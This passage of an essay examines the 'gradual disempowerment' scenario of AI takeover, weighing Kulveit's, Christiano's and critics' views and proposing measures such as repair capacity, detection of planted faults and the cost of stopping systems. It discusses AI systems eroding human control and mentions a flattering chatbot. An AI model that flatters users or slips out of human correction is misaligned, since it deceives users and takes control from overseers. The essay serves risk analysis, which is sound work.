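Elections are a more ordinary form of resistance. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. In the comments on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a co-author said many chief executives already don't really understand most of what goes on in their companies. A sceptic agreed but said companies still largely serve their shareholders' interests. He or she asked how shareholders would lose their wealth, and what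 would stop a politician from winning by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. The sceptic thought power was more likely to end up with a few people than with machines.

This objection is serious because rule by a few wealthy people would be terrible for most of humanity but is not the outcome the paper describes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that voting could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, gives the example of a company board that overrules its AI, after which the share price plummets because the AI had a much better strategy. In both cases people keep their formal authority, but using it is difficult or leaves them worse off.

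Kulveit also complains that people respond to each part of the problem by pointing to another institution. They say that if workers lose economic power, the state will redistribute income; if the state stops responding to citizens, democratic culture will restrain it; and if culture drifts, the economy or the government will correct it. He finds each answer reasonable by itself but thinks they could all fail together, since the three institutions all serve people partly because they need people. This is a good reason not to count the three as independent safeguards, though it does not show that they will fail.

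Historical precedent doesn't settle the question. Defenders of the gradual view point out that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has hardly any say in them. Critics reply that English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution and the threat of further revolts, which looks more like the conflict Jedlička expects.

### Observations that would separate the views

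Both sides expect people to correct many problems in the next few years, so successful repairs alone are weak evidence for either side. The speed and cost of repairs are better evidence. Suppose 100 serious faults appear in the first year, when people can fix 200. If the number of new faults grows by 50% a year and repair capacity grows by 20%, people can fix every fault for four years but fall behind in the fifth.

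| Year | New faults | Faults people can fix | Capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 2 | 150 | 240 | 63% |
| 3 | 225 | 288 | 78% |
| 4 | 338 | 346 | 98% |
| 5 | 506 | 415 | over 100% |

People fix every fault for four years and then fall behind in the fifth. Counting only unrepaired faults would give no warning of this, but measuring spare capacity would. If AI helped people fix faults and their capacity also grew by 50% a year, as Shulman and Shah might expect, they would never fall behind.

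These figures are invented, but researchers could measure similar trends in real systems.

| What to measure | If the scenario is right | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Time until someone discovers a serious gap | It grows as systems improve | It stays short or falls |
| Time from discovery to a lasting fix | It grows, and more fixes fail | It stays the same or falls |
| Cost of stopping or changing the system | It rises as alternatives disappear | It stays affordable |
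| Share of planted faults that people find with AI's help | It falls with each generation of AI | It stays the same or rises |
| Effect of votes, strikes and lawsuits | They delay systems but rarely change what they optimise | They change what systems optimise |

Discovery times can be misleading. A company that starts searching its old records will find old problems, so its average discovery time may rise because it has become more careful. People also tend to find the easy faults first. Researchers could avoid both problems by planting faults, because they would know how many there were. If reviewers found 80 out of 100 planted faults in one generation of systems and 60 out of 100 equally serious ones in the next, oversight would be getting worse. However, people can plant only faults they understand, and Christiano worries most about faults that people don't understand.

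Cases from weak systems may provide little evidence for either view. Suppose someone considers the scenario and the critics' view equally likely, and thinks people have a 90% chance of correcting a flattering chatbot if the scenario is right and a 95% chance if the critics are. If people do correct it, the probability that the critics are right rises only from 50% to about 51%, whereas a failure to correct it would raise the probability of the scenario to about 67%. Failures to control systems that everyone expected people to control therefore deserve more attention than successes.

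If a failed repair makes the scenario more likely, a successful one must make it at least slightly less likely. Christiano's account makes this easy to forget, because he expects repairs to work for a while and thinks that people who handle small failures well may get no medium-sized warning before a large one. A defender could therefore treat successful repairs as the expected early stage and failed ones as the start of the final stage. Defenders also disagree about what that final stage would look like. One who replied to the LessWrong critique imagined people leading excellent lives with little control over the future, but found that none of about six others shared this picture. Because supporters disagree about whether life would get better or worse, data on well-being can't test the scenario.

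Critics can make the same mistake. Jedlička says that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, so a long period without resistance would not refute him. To make their views testable, both sides would have to state in advance which of these measures they expect to change, by how much and by when. Annual figures might be too infrequent, because they would provide at most one or two data points if only about a year passes between things going seriously wrong and a takeover by machines, as Christiano suggested.
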